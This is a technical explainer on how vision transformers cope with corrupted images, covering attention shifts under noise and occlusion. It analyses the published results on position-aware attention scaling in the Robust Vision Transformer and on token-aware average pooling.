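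Corruption is more likely to make another token receive the most attention when it changes the logits more relative to the top token's lead. If noise added an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 to every logit, the highest of 195 other logits starting at 0 would reach about 5.5 on average. It would often exceed a top logit that started at 6, but rarely one that started at 10. Concentrated attention therefore makes a model unstable only if the corruption also changes the logits by an amount comparable to the top token's lead.

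### When attention moves away from damaged patches

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, reached a more favourable view of attention. They compared DeiT-small with ResNet50, a convolutional network of similar size, after training both with the same recipe. From images that both models classified correctly, they selected 10,000 and applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at the highest severity, to random patches. The fooling rate is the percentage of these images that a model then gets wrong:

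| Corrupted patches (of 196) | DeiT-small | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 96 | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| 160 | 22.1% | 43.4% |
| 196 | 38.9% | 49.8% |

DeiT-small did better than ResNet50 at every level. Its advantage was widest when many patches were corrupted but some remained intact, and it narrowed once the whole image was corrupted. Corrupting the last 36 patches raised DeiT-small's fooling rate by 16.8 points, compared with 1.8 points for the first 32. For ResNet50, the last 36 added only 6.4 points. The smaller pair, DeiT-tiny and ResNet18, shows the same pattern.

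Gu and colleagues attribute the advantage to attention, which they found gives less weight to corrupted patches on the main object. The supplement, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, adds that corrupted patches in the background draw attention away slightly, while most of it stays on the object. The evidence about attention is visual and comes from example images and attention rollout, which combines the maps from all layers to estimate how much each input patch contributes. The fooling rates cover far more images but don't show how the transformer achieves its advantage.

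Adversarial patches had the opposite effect. When Gu and colleagues optimised the pixels of a single patch to cause an error, the attack succeeded 61.5 percent of the time on DeiT-small and 30.6 percent on ResNet50. With two patches, the rates were 95.4 and 59.3 percent. They also calculated how strongly each model's output responded to each pixel. The attacked patch covers 0.5 percent of the image, but it accounted for about 2 percent of the total response in DeiT-small and 0.4 percent in ResNet50. Attention rollout also showed that the patch drew attention towards itself.

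The finding that attention avoids corrupted patches is compatible with the instability that Guo and colleagues report, because the two results concern different kinds of damage. When noise covers 32 patches, the other 164 still provide usable queries, keys and values, and the model can shift attention towards them. Noise over the whole image leaves no intact patches. The sharp rise in DeiT-small's fooling rate over the last 36 patches fits this explanation.

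Occlusion is harder to reconcile, because it also leaves most of the image intact. Occluding about 20 patches lowered RVT-B's accuracy by 11.2 points, or roughly 14 percent of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly. Corrupting 32 patches made DeiT-small misclassify only 1.8 percent. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the models differ and the 15 corruptions include mild ones such as brightness. But the confidence example also suggests that occlusion does more harm. Noise added to a patch leaves most of its content, while occlusion removes it and puts an unfamiliar pattern in its place. Guo and colleagues note that the weak effect they found for added noise agrees with Gu and colleagues' results.

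Attention stability also falls when a model shifts attention away from damaged patches. Suppose a row gives 67 percent of its weight to a patch on a dog's face, and something then covers that patch. If the model redirects the weight to an intact patch on the dog's body, the similarity between the two rows is 0.006, the same as if noise had moved the peak to irrelevant background. Helpful and harmful shifts lower stability equally, so a model with perfect stability under occlusion would keep attending to patches that no longer show the object.

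### Do attention shifts cause the errors?

Damage to an image changes the tokens, and the changed tokens alter both the attention weights and the values that the weights multiply. A shifted map and a wrong answer can therefore occur together even if the shift did no harm. For one output token, let a_j and v_j be the weights and values on the clean image, and a′_j and v′_j those on the damaged copy. The change in the attention output splits into two parts:

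change = [sum of (a′_j − a_j) v′_j] + [sum of a_j (v′_j − v_j)]

The first sum comes from the shift in attention and the second from damage to the content. Attention stability measures only how far the weights have moved, so it leaves out the second sum and ignores the value vectors in the first.

Guo and colleagues write that attention shifts have a "direct and severe impact on accuracy", citing evidence that occlusion lowers both attention stability and accuracy. But covering a dog's eyes removes information that would help any classifier, so accuracy could fall even if the attention shift had no effect. Guo and colleagues also report the two effects as separate distributions over random masks. Comparing stability and errors for each mask would at least show whether the occlusions that shift attention most also cause the most errors, though even a strong correlation could reflect how much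 of the object was covered.

The evidence that attention causes the error is stronger for adversarial patches. Gu and colleagues tested Mixer, a network that also processes images as patches but has no attention, and found that a single adversarial patch fooled it only 31.4 percent of the time, about as often as ResNet50. They also flattened the attention weights of an already trained DeiT by raising the softmax temperature, which made such attacks less successful. But common corruptions aren't designed to attract attention, so the same mechanism may matter much less for noise or blur.

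*Activation patching*, a technique that copies internal results from one run of a model into another, offers a more direct test on common corruptions. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) applied it to three models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The experiment ran a corrupted image through each model, replaced the output of one attention layer or one of the small token-processing networks in the image encoder with the output from the clean image, and let the rest of the run continue. It then measured the margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the average score of the wrong ones, and computed

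recovered share = (patched margin − corrupted margin) / (clean margin − corrupted margin)

A value of 1 means that the replacement fully restored the clean margin, and 0 means that it made no difference. The tests used 100 images for each of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5. Replacement at attention layers in the middle of the encoder restored part of the lost margin for nearly every corruption, although the exact layers varied by model.

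This result shows that clean attention outputs can repair some of the damage. Those outputs combine clean weights with clean values, so replacing the corrupted outputs removes the effects of corruption on both. The shift in attention weights could therefore account for most of the recovery or hardly any of it.

Researchers could separate the two with a narrower swap, inserting only the clean attention map into the corrupted run and leaving the damaged values in place. If accuracy recovered, the shift would be a cause of the errors. The reverse swap, with the corrupted map and clean values, would show how much harm the shift does by itself. Editing attention maps during a run is feasible. *AtPatch* (2026) describes a tool that detects anomalous columns, replaces them with an average column from normal images and rescales the map, though its purpose is to counter hidden backdoors and unfair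 predictions.

Such an experiment would need careful interpretation for occluded images, because a clean map may direct most of its weight to a patch that is now covered. Restoring that map could reduce accuracy even if some of the model's other attention shifts were harmful. The choice of corruption also matters. *Where To Look?* (2026) traced causal effects in the image encoders of several vision-language models, using both blur and a corruption produced by a diffusion model. The correlation between causal importance and spatial alignment was weak in most cases, but for one model, LLaVA-NeXT, it changed from 0.042 under the diffusion corruption to −0.022 under blur. Results from a swap experiment on Gaussian noise alone might therefore not apply to other corruptions.

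The fine-tuning experiments by Gao and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They trained separate copies of their model on 10,000 images with Gaussian blur or noise at one of three severities. The "adversarial" in the paper's title refers to training on these corruptions, not on computed attacks. Accuracy on 1,000 new blurred images rose from 64.9 percent to 75.3 percent for the copy trained on the strongest blur, and the correct class emerged at an earlier layer on average. Accuracy hardly changed on clean images or on the type of corruption a model had not been trained on.

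Fine-tuning on blur reduced the gap in attention entropy between clean and blurred images, as one would expect if steadier attention helped. Fine-tuning on noise also improved accuracy on noisy images, but its entropy gap differed from the original model's mainly in layers 2 to 5, and much less in later layers. Better accuracy therefore doesn't seem to require a change in attention spread that persists through the later layers. The favoured tokens could still have become more stable, since entropy stays the same when the peak moves from one token to another.

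To look for changes in what the model represents, Gao and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the second-to-last layer. These networks break each token vector down into a small number of active features. Fine-tuning barely changed the similarity between the features of clean and blurred images, so the gain in accuracy didn't come from making these features much more alike. The study changed the whole model and never altered attention separately, so it can't show whether the changes in attention contributed to the gain.

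Transformers also appear to dampen noise internally. Zhou and colleagues fed Gaussian noise into a Small vision transformer and tracked how strongly it disturbed the token features. The disturbance shrank rapidly through the middle blocks as the tokens formed fewer and more distinct groups, and by the end it had shrunk more than in ResNet-50. The trend was even clearer in a Small FAN model without convolutional early stages. Guo and colleagues found severe shifts in the attention maps of a larger, hybrid FAN. If that model dampens noise in the same way, its features must become steadier even as its attention moves, and part of the shift would have little effect on the prediction. Measuring feature disturbance and attention shifts in the same model, on the same images, would test this.

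## Position-aware attention scaling in the Robust Vision Transformer

When corruption raises a patch's logit by several units, softmax can give that patch much of a row's attention. Position-aware attention scaling (PAAS) multiplies each logit by a learned factor before softmax, which weakens these jumps for some pairs of positions. Mao and colleagues introduced PAAS in RVT*, the extended version of their Robust Vision Transformer, along with a new data augmentation method. RVT* does well on ImageNet-C, but most of its lead over DeiT comes from other parts of the design.

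### How the scaling works

Standard attention divides every query-key dot product by the same number, √d. PAAS makes the scaling depend on the pair of positions:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ⊙ (W_p / √d)) V

Here W_p is a learned N by N matrix, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. PAAS multiplies z(i,j), the ordinary logit between tokens i and j, by w(i,j), the matching entry of W_p. After training, W_p is the same for every image.

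Because W_p distinguishes one position from another, Mao and colleagues use it in place of the position embedding. A position embedding adds position information to the token, so each dot product mixes comparisons of content with content, content with position, and position with position. PAAS separates the content comparisons in QKᵀ from the position information in W_p.

The formula doesn't limit the entries of W_p, but an implementation can. Shi, Song and colleagues (2022) proposed a different attention mechanism in *Visual Attention Emerges from Recurrent Sparse Reconstruction*, and their released code includes an adapted copy of RVT, *robust_models.py*. There, a sigmoid maps each learned entry to a multiplier between 0 and 1. An entry of 0 becomes 0.5, and an entry of −2.2 becomes 0.1. This version of PAAS can therefore shrink a logit but can't enlarge it or reverse its sign.

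### A multiplier is not a mask

Mao and colleagues describe W_p as a "soft attention mask", but it works differently from a true mask, which removes a token from the row whatever its logit. A small multiplier in W_p moves a logit towards zero, whether it is positive or negative. With a multiplier of 0.1, a logit of 4 becomes 0.4, which lowers the token's weight, while a logit of −4 becomes −0.4, which raises it.

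Suppose a row has three tokens with logits 4, 0 and −4. The attention weights depend on which of them PAAS scales down:

| Multipliers | Token with logit 4 | Token with logit 0 | Token with logit −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every token | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 for the first token only | 0.594 | 0.398 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 for the last token only | 0.970 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 for every token | 0.472 | 0.316 | 0.212 |

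Scaling down the last token's logit makes its weight about 36 times larger. Even a multiplier of 0 wouldn't exclude a token, because a logit of 0 still adds e⁰ = 1 to the softmax total. If all the other logits were −2, that token would get more than seven times the weight of any other.

PAAS can still come close to masking if the logits are mostly large and positive. Ordinary softmax gives the same weights for logits of 14, 10 and 6 as for 4, 0 and −4, since only the differences matter. But if PAAS multiplies the 14 by 0.1, the logits become 1.4, 10 and 6, and the first token's weight falls below 0.0002. The query and key projections in *robust_models.py* include learned bias terms, so a model could shift its logits upwards. Whether PAAS acts as a mask therefore depends on the trained model's logits as well as W_p.

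### What this does to noise

PAAS multiplies any change that corruption makes to a logit by the same factor as the logit itself. For example, in a row of 196 tokens where one nearby patch has a logit of 4 and a multiplier of 1, and every other logit is 0, the nearby patch gets 22 percent of the attention. If noise raises the logit of a distant patch from 0 to 6, then without PAAS the distant patch gets 62 percent of the attention and the nearby patch drops to 8 percent. With a multiplier of 0.1, the distant patch's scaled logit is only 0.6, so it gets less than 1 percent and the nearby patch keeps almost all of its 22 percent.

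This protection requires different multipliers within a row. If every token had the same multiplier, PAAS would shrink the leading token's advantage and the errors by the same proportion. The attention would be more even, which usually raises its measured stability, but noise would be just as likely to make another token score highest. The model could also undo a uniform reduction by learning queries and keys with larger norms.

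PAAS can't adapt to damage in a particular image because W_p is fixed after training. If a pair of positions has a low multiplier, PAAS scales down its attention score whether both patches are intact and informative or one is corrupted. If noise corrupts a patch whose pairs have multipliers near 1, PAAS offers almost no protection.

### Cost and fixed image size

A 14 by 14 grid has 196 tokens, so each PAAS matrix has 196² = 38,416 entries. In *robust_models.py*, every head has its own matrix in each layer that uses PAAS. The Tiny model uses PAAS in 10 layers with six heads each, which makes 60 matrices and about 2.3 million parameters. Mao and colleagues report a matching increase, from 8.6 million parameters in RVT-Ti to 10.9 million in RVT-Ti*. An ordinary position embedding for a model this size would need 37,632 numbers in total, slightly fewer than a single PAAS matrix.

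The copied code uses PAAS in the first five of 12 layers in both the Small and the Base model. This adds about 1.2 million parameters to the Small model, again in line with the published count. In the Base model, five layers with 12 heads each would add 2.3 million parameters, but the published increase is 5.6 million. Matrices for every head in all 12 layers would add about 5.5 million, so the published RVT-B* probably used PAAS in every layer.

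PAAS adds one multiplication per logit, which is a negligible amount of computation. In the Tiny model, this comes to about 2.3 million multiplications per image, out of about 1.3 billion operations in total, but the model's parameter count grows by 27 percent.

W_p also ties the model to one image size. An image of 384 by 384 pixels would have 576 patches, and each matrix would need 331,776 entries, nearly nine times as many as for 196 patches. For a street scene of 2048 by 1024 pixels, a single matrix would have about 67 million entries, almost three-quarters of the parameters in the whole RVT-B* model. To run a trained model at a new resolution, a user would have to interpolate or retrain the matrices. The copied code does neither and accepts only 196 tokens in the layers that use PAAS. The Tiny model's last two layers, which work on a smaller 7-by-7 token grid, have no PAAS.

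### The rest of RVT

RVT differs from DeiT in several ways besides PAAS. In *robust_models.py*, two convolutions with a pooling step between them turn the image into tokens, whereas DeiT uses a single linear map. RVT averages the final patch tokens instead of reading a class token. In the Tiny and Small models, the network after each attention step includes a 3 by 3 convolution, which combines each token with its immediate neighbours. These convolutions also provide some information about position, so W_p isn't its only source in these models.

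RVT* adds patch-wise augmentation to PAAS. Standard augmentation changes a training image as a whole, so all its patches undergo the same transformation. Mao and colleagues keep that step and then also alter individual patches, so that the relations between patches vary too. Each of three changes has a 10 percent chance of being applied:

- a random crop that keeps 85 to 100 percent of the patch, resized to the original patch size
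- a horizontal flip
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01

If the three draws are independent for each patch, about 27 percent of patches (53 out of 196) change in some way. Mao and colleagues point out that they use only simple transformations, unlike popular augmentation methods that overlap with ImageNet-C. However, Gaussian noise is one of the ImageNet-C corruptions, though the noise used here is much fainter than in the severe versions in the test.

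### How much RVT* gains, and from what

Mao and colleagues compare the three designs at three sizes. The FGSM column gives accuracy under the single-step adversarial attack:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | mCE | FGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.7 | 72.2% | 71.1 | 22.3% |
| RVT-Ti | 8.6 | 78.4% | 58.2 | 34.8% |
| RVT-Ti* | 10.9 | 79.2% | 57.0 | 42.7% |
| DeiT-S | 22.1 | 79.9% | 54.6 | 40.7% |
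| RVT-S | 22.1 | 81.7% | 50.1 | 51.3% |
| RVT-S* | 23.3 | 81.9% | 49.4 | 51.8% |
| DeiT-B | 86.6 | 82.0% | 48.5 | 46.4% |
| RVT-B | 86.2 | 82.5% | 47.3 | 52.3% |
| RVT-B* | 91.8 | 82.7% | 46.8 | 53.0% |

In the Tiny model, the other RVT components lower the mCE by 12.9 points, and PAAS and patch-wise augmentation together lower it by a further 1.2. The same two additions lower it by 0.7 points in the Small model and 0.5 in the Base model. Mao and colleagues highlight that RVT-S* beats DeepAugment, a training method for ResNet-50 that led the ImageNet-C leaderboard with an mCE of 53.6. RVT-S, the same model without PAAS or patch-wise augmentation, also beats it. ConViT-B, another transformer without PAAS, has an mCE of 46.9, almost the same as RVT-B*.

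Part of the improvement also reflects better accuracy in general. AlexNet gets roughly 80 percent of the ImageNet-C images wrong, so 0.8 points of accuracy correspond to about one point of mCE. RVT-Ti* is 0.8 points more accurate than RVT-Ti on clean images. The same increase on corrupted images would lower mCE by about 1.0, which is most of the 1.2-point gain. In the two larger models, clean accuracy rises by only 0.2 points, which would account for about 0.25 points of mCE and leave a slightly larger part of the gain that could be specific to corrupted images.

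The two additions bring similarly modest gains on other kinds of unusual images. Accuracy rises by 0.8 to 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, depending on model size, and by 0.2 to 0.8 points on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, the Tiny and Base models improve slightly, but the Small model falls from 35.0 to 34.7 percent.

### Separating PAAS from the augmentation

In an ablation on RVT-Ti, Mao and colleagues compared PAAS with the learned position embedding of the original vision transformer, using each in different numbers of layers:

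| Layers | Clean, position embedding | Clean, PAAS | FGSM, position embedding | FGSM, PAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 78.2% | 78.4% | 34.1% | 34.3% |
| 0–5 | 78.4% | 78.6% | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| 0–10 | 78.4% | 78.6% | 34.8% | 35.3% |

PAAS does slightly better in every row. An advantage of 0.2 points on clean images is 100 of the 50,000 validation images, and the table gives one figure per setting with no margin of error. Under FGSM, the advantage is between 0.2 and 0.6 points. Using PAAS in only the first five layers gives almost all of that advantage, which may explain why the copied code stops there for the larger models.

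RVT-Ti* is 7.9 points more accurate than RVT-Ti under FGSM, but PAAS accounts for only about 0.5 of those points in the ablation. Most of the rest appears to come from the augmentation. Mao and colleagues tested six combinations of the three patch changes on RVT-Ti, and all six gave between 41.3 and 42.0 percent accuracy under FGSM. Gaussian noise was the most effective single change. It isn't clear whether these models also used PAAS. If they didn't, the augmentation alone accounts for at least 6.5 of the 7.9 points, and PAAS could have added about a point to reach the 42.7 percent of RVT-Ti*. If they did, PAAS probably contributed closer to the half point found in the ablation.

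Even with both PAAS and the augmentation, the larger models gain far less under FGSM, only 0.5 points for Small and 0.7 for Base. The large effect of the augmentation in the Tiny model therefore doesn't occur in the larger models.

Mao and colleagues write that PAAS also helps with common corruptions, but their ablation tests it only on clean images and under FGSM. The mCE gains of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.5 points come from PAAS and patch-wise augmentation combined. Unless the augmentation makes a model worse on ImageNet-C, which seems unlikely, PAAS could have contributed at most these amounts. Training RVT with PAAS but without the augmentation, and testing it on ImageNet-C, would measure the effect of PAAS directly.

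### Adding both techniques to other small models

Mao and colleagues also added PAAS and patch-wise augmentation to three other Tiny transformers, including ConViT and PiT. ConViT encourages some of its attention heads to focus on nearby patches, much like a convolution, and PiT shrinks its token grid in stages.

| Model | Clean accuracy, before → after | FGSM accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
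| DeiT-Ti | 72.2% → 74.4% | 22.3% → 29.9% |
| ConViT-Ti | 73.3% → 74.4% | 24.7% → 30.7% |
| PiT-Ti | 72.9% → 74.3% | 20.4% → 27.7% |

On average, clean accuracy rises by 1.6 points and FGSM accuracy by 7.0, so the techniques clearly work outside RVT, at least in small models. But each model used both at once, and the FGSM gains are about as large as in RVT-Ti, where the augmentation produced most of the gain. The comparison is therefore good evidence that patch-wise augmentation transfers but weak evidence that PAAS does. It also doesn't include scores for common corruptions. The improved DeiT-Ti remains well below the plain RVT-Ti on both measures, so the two techniques don't make up for the other differences in architecture.

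### Does PAAS make attention steadier?

The evidence that PAAS changes attention as intended is a plot by Mao and colleagues. It shows how the third patch of an adversarial image distributes its attention in the third layer, with and without PAAS. Without PAAS, the patch attends to unrelated regions, whereas with PAAS it attends mainly to regions that matter for the classification. Mao and colleagues attribute this to small multipliers that suppress redundant positions.

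W_p has the same entries for every image, so it can't locate the object in a given image. Any focus on that object has to come from the queries and keys. W_p could still learn that some positions are less useful on average, for example because photographers tend to place the object near the centre. Noise and blur may also disturb attention differently from an adversarial attack. Comparing attention stability with and without PAAS over many corrupted images would be much more informative than a single row of one map.

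In this picture, narrower attention also counts as an improvement. Guo and colleagues later took nearly the opposite view, and found that RVT-B overfocuses more severely than FAN-B-Hybrid. Mao and colleagues use the name RVT-B, without an asterisk, for the model without PAAS, so this finding alone doesn't show that PAAS failed to prevent overfocusing.

PAAS might still not prevent attention from concentrating on a few tokens. It could weaken a dominant column of the attention map by learning small multipliers for it in every row, which would work if the dominant tokens were always at the same positions. But if many of them are attention sinks, their positions vary from image to image, and a fixed matrix can't adjust to those changes. Lower multipliers across the whole map might make attention more even, but the training objective of RVT* doesn't reward keeping them low.

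## Token-aware average pooling

Guo and colleagues introduced token-aware average pooling (TAP) in 2023. TAP averages each token with some of its neighbours before self-attention, and a small network sets the range of the averaging based on the image. This changes the tokens from which a layer computes its logits, whereas PAAS rescales the logits themselves with a matrix that is the same for every image. After the averaging, a patch next to an important one carries some of the same content, which should spread the weight over more columns of the attention map.

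### The algorithm

TAP treats the tokens as a grid, which in FAN-B-Hybrid has 14 by 14 positions with 448 numbers at each. It then processes the grid as follows:

1. K parallel branches each produce a version of the grid. The first branch leaves every token unchanged. Each of the others replaces a token with the average of nine tokens, namely the token itself and eight neighbours at a spacing d. This spacing is the dilation, and it runs from 1 to K − 1.
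2. A dilation predictor, made of two 3 by 3 convolutions, computes K scores for each token. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.
3. TAP multiplies the branch outputs by these weights and adds them up. The sum goes into self-attention in place of the original token.

Let x(r, c) be the token in row r and column c of the grid. For d of 1 or more, the output of a branch is

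P_d(r, c) = [sum of x(r + da, c + db) over a and b in {−1, 0, 1}] / 9

and with w_d(r, c) as the weights from the predictor, the new token is

y(r, c) = w_0(r, c) x(r, c) + w_1(r, c) P_1(r, c) + … + w_(K−1)(r, c) P_(K−1)(r, c)

Guo and colleagues set K to 4, so the dilations are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table shows which neighbours each dilation reaches from the centre of a 7 by 7 grid. A dot marks a token that no branch uses, and every branch uses the centre token.

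| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | · | · | 3 | · | · | 3 |
| **2** | · | 2 | · | 2 | · | 2 | · |
| **3** | · | · | 1 | 1 | 1 | · | · |
| **4** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **5** | · | · | 1 | 1 | 1 | · | · |
| **6** | · | 2 | · | 2 | · | 2 | · |
| **7** | 3 | · | · | 3 | · | · | 3 |

Suppose the predictor gives the centre token weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the four dilations. The original token then makes up 0.4 + (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/9, or about 47 percent, of the new one. Each neighbour marked 1 contributes 3.3 percent, each marked 2 contributes 2.2 percent and each marked 3 contributes 1.1 percent. A token with a weight near 1 on the first branch passes through almost unchanged, so TAP can avoid almost all averaging where it doesn't help.

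The predictor bases its weights on a 5 by 5 neighbourhood, the area covered by two successive 3 by 3 convolutions. The tokens marked 3 lie outside this area, so the predictor sets the weight of the widest branch without direct access to the eight neighbours that branch adds. However, earlier attention layers may already have mixed some of their content into nearer tokens.

Earlier transformers also mixed neighbouring tokens around the attention step. Guo and colleagues mention CvT, which uses convolutions, and MViTv2, which uses average pooling. Both apply the same operation to every token, whereas TAP computes a separate mixture for each token in each image.

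### Why dilation instead of larger kernels

Averaging over a larger square would be a simpler way to reach further, but Guo and colleagues avoid this because the squares of adjacent tokens overlap so much that the averages become nearly identical. Two tokens side by side share 6 of the 9 tokens in their 3 by 3 squares, 20 of 25 in 5 by 5 squares and 42 of 49 in 7 by 7 squares. With a dilation of 2 or 3, they share none of the tokens they average over.

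A larger square also reduces the token's own share of the average, from 1/9 in a 3 by 3 square to 1/25 in a 5 by 5 square. A dilated branch always averages nine tokens, so the share stays at 1/9 at any dilation, but the branch skips most of the tokens in the area it spans. At dilation 3, it spans a 7 by 7 square, half the width of a 14 by 14 grid, but averages only 9 of the square's 49 tokens.

### How pooling could widen the columns

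Self-attention computes each key as a linear function of its token, so if it works directly on the pooled tokens, averaging the tokens also averages their keys. For a given query, a pooled token's logit is then the average of the logits its neighbours would have had separately.

In the earlier row of 196 tokens, one logit is 6 and the rest are 0, so the leading token receives 67 percent of the weight. With fixed 3 by 3 pooling, that token and its eight neighbours all get a logit of 6/9, or 0.67. Each of the nine then receives just under 1 percent of the weight, and the peak almost disappears. Training could restore the contrast by producing queries and keys with larger norms. If the nine pooled tokens ended up with logits of 4, each would receive 8 percent of the weight, for a total of 72 percent, so attention would still concentrate on one region but would be shared among nine columns.

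This protects the attention map against small movements of the peak. If noise moved the centre of that region by one patch, six of the nine columns would stay the same, and the cosine similarity between the old and new rows would be about 0.68, compared with 0.006 without pooling. If noise moved the region to a distant part of the image, the similarity would be about 0.04 even with pooling.

Attention maps from models trained with TAP fit this description. Guo and colleagues observe that both FAN-B-Hybrid and RVT-B give more weight to tokens around the most important ones. They still see attention shift when they add Gaussian noise, but its similarity measured over all of ImageNet is higher than in the baseline.

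TAP is less effective at reducing the similarity between attention rows, because it also averages the tokens that supply the queries, and adjacent tokens with similar queries attend to similar places. The same paper introduces the attention diversification loss (ADL), which penalises similar rows directly.

Spreading attention over more columns doesn't necessarily bring in more information. If TAP averaged a high-norm token, like those in DINOv2, with eight ordinary ones before any rescaling, the high-norm token would dominate the average, and its neighbours would become partial copies of it. The attention map would then look less concentrated, even though the layer still drew mostly on one token. Whether this happens in FAN or RVT is unknown.

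### Comparison with fixed pooling and convolution

Guo and colleagues compared several ways of mixing neighbouring tokens in FAN-B-Hybrid. The multi-kernel version of TAP keeps the branches and the predictor but uses larger squares instead of dilation.

| Added to FAN-B-Hybrid | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50.4 | 11.7 | 83.9% | 46.1 |
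| fixed 3 by 3 pooling | 50.4 | 11.7 | 83.6% | 45.6 |
| fixed 5 by 5 pooling | 50.4 | 11.7 | 82.7% | 45.5 |
| 3 by 3 convolution | 79.4 | 17.3 | 84.0% | 45.9 |
| 5 by 5 convolution | 130.7 | 27.4 | 84.4% | 45.8 |
| multi-kernel TAP | 50.7 | 11.8 | 84.1% | 45.5 |
| TAP | 50.7 | 11.8 | 84.3% | 44.9 |

TAP has the lowest mCE. Only the 5 by 5 convolution has higher clean accuracy, and it more than doubles the size of the model. But fixed 3 by 3 pooling, which has no learned parameters, improves mCE by 0.5 points, compared with 1.2 points for TAP.

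The convolutions help less than plain averaging on corrupted images, even though a 3 by 3 convolution could learn to compute the same average. The smaller gain must come from the weights they learn instead. They probably learn from the training images to pick out fine detail, which noise and blur damage.

Fixed pooling looks even better after accounting for its lower clean accuracy. If one point of mCE again counts as about 0.8 points of actual error, corruption lowers accuracy by 20.8 points for the baseline, 20.2 with TAP, 20.1 with fixed 3 by 3 pooling and 19.1 with fixed 5 by 5 pooling. Much of TAP's advantage over fixed pooling therefore seems to be that it avoids the loss of clean accuracy. TAP is still the better choice for someone who needs the fewest errors on both clean and corrupted images.

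Dilation accounts for much of this advantage. Multi-kernel TAP also computes separate weights for each token, yet its mCE is no better than that of fixed 5 by 5 pooling. Replacing the larger squares with dilated ones lowers the mCE by another 0.6 points and raises clean accuracy by 0.2.

The table has no model that uses all four dilations with the same weights for every token, so it can't show how much the predictor contributes. A fixed mixture of the original token and its dilated averages might achieve most of the gain. Guo and colleagues also don't report which weights the predictor gives to object, background or corrupted patches. They have released code and pretrained models, so other researchers could record these weights on clean and corrupted images.

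TAP also improved RVT-B, lowering its mCE from 46.8 to 45.5 and raising clean accuracy from 82.6 to 83.0 percent. This baseline has the same mCE and number of parameters as the RVT-B* of Mao and colleagues, so it is probably the version with PAAS, despite its name. If so, RVT-B overfocused even with PAAS, and TAP lowered its mCE by a further 1.3 points, about as much as in FAN-B-Hybrid.

### How many branches, and in which layers

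With K = 1, TAP has only the unchanged branch, so the model is the same as the baseline. Guo and colleagues found that the mCE of FAN-B-Hybrid falls as K rises from 1 to 4 but does not improve significantly further at 5 or 6. They suggest that good weights are harder for the predictor to learn with so many candidate areas. More branches also need more memory, so they chose K = 4.

The grid size may also explain why the gains stop. At dilation 3, 132 of the 196 tokens are too close to an edge to have all eight neighbours. This rises to 160 at dilation 4 and 180 at dilation 5, so branches beyond the fourth have complete neighbourhoods for very few tokens. If this is the main limit, larger images should benefit from larger values of K.

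Comparing the K = 2 model with fixed 3 by 3 pooling would be informative. Both average over the same nine tokens, but with K = 2 each token has its own balance between the average and its original content. Guo and colleagues plot the mCE of the K = 2 model but don't give the value.

To find out where TAP matters, they also added it to only some of the layers:

| Layers with TAP | Clean accuracy | mCE |
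|---|---|---|
| none | 83.9% | 46.1 |
| shallow (first 30 percent) | 84.1% | 45.7 |
| middle and deep (remaining 70 percent) | 84.3% | 45.0 |
| all | 84.3% | 44.9 |

Adding TAP to the middle and deep layers improves mCE by 1.1 points, while adding it to the shallow layers improves it by only 0.4. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that TAP helps most where overfocusing is severe. But the deeper group contains more than twice as many layers. In a 16-layer model, the shallow 30 percent is about 5 layers and the other 70 percent about 11, so the gain is roughly 0.08 points per shallow layer and 0.10 per deeper layer. With one training result per setting and no margin of error, that difference is too small to interpret. A fairer test would compare a model with TAP in five shallow layers to one with TAP in five deep layers.

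Applying TAP in the shallow layers lowers the mCE even though the attention maps there show little overfocusing to correct. This is a problem for the overfocusing explanation. Steadier tokens from the early layers could still make attention in later layers more stable, but averaging could also help in ways unrelated to attention.

### Cost

For a grid of H by W tokens with C numbers each, Guo and colleagues count 11HWCK + 9HWK² operations for TAP and 4HWC² + 2(HW)²C for a self-attention layer. With H = W = 14, C = 448 and K = 4, TAP takes 3.9 million operations, about 2 percent of the 192 million for attention. The predictor's first convolution, which reduces 448 numbers per token to 4, accounts for four-fifths of TAP's operations. TAP adds less than 1 percent to the whole model's computation.

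Token-aware average pooling also adds few parameters. The predictor's two convolutions have 9 × 448 × 4 + 9 × 4 × 4 = 16,272 weights, or about 0.26 million over 16 layers, which is consistent with the published increase of 0.3 million.

Unlike PAAS, TAP has no matrix tied to a fixed number of tokens, so the same weights work on a grid of any size. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while part of the computation in attention grows with the square of that number. For a street scene of 2048 by 1024 pixels with 16-pixel patches, TAP would take about 0.2 percent as many operations as a standard attention layer. But the averaging would cover a much smaller part of the picture, spanning 7 of 128 columns at dilation 3 instead of 7 of 14.

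### Does the gain come from attention?

TAP replaces the tokens before the layer computes queries, keys and values. It can therefore make a model more robust by stabilizing the attention weights, by making the values they combine cleaner, or both.

Part of the gain may be independent of attention. In models that use only TAP, the attention maps still shift under noise, yet the mCE falls by 1.2 points. Averaging can also reduce noise by itself, and *Your Attention Matters* (2025) suggests that local filters and smoothing may give convolutional networks some robustness to small perturbations. Zhou and colleagues note that ConvNeXt, a convolutional network without self-attention, competes well with transformers on corrupted images. Its Base version has an mCE of 46.8, close to the 46.1 of FAN-B-Hybrid.

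The gain from fixed pooling doesn't settle the question, because fixed pooling also changes the queries and keys and so could steady attention as TAP is supposed to. Guo and colleagues don't report attention maps or stability for the models that use fixed pooling.

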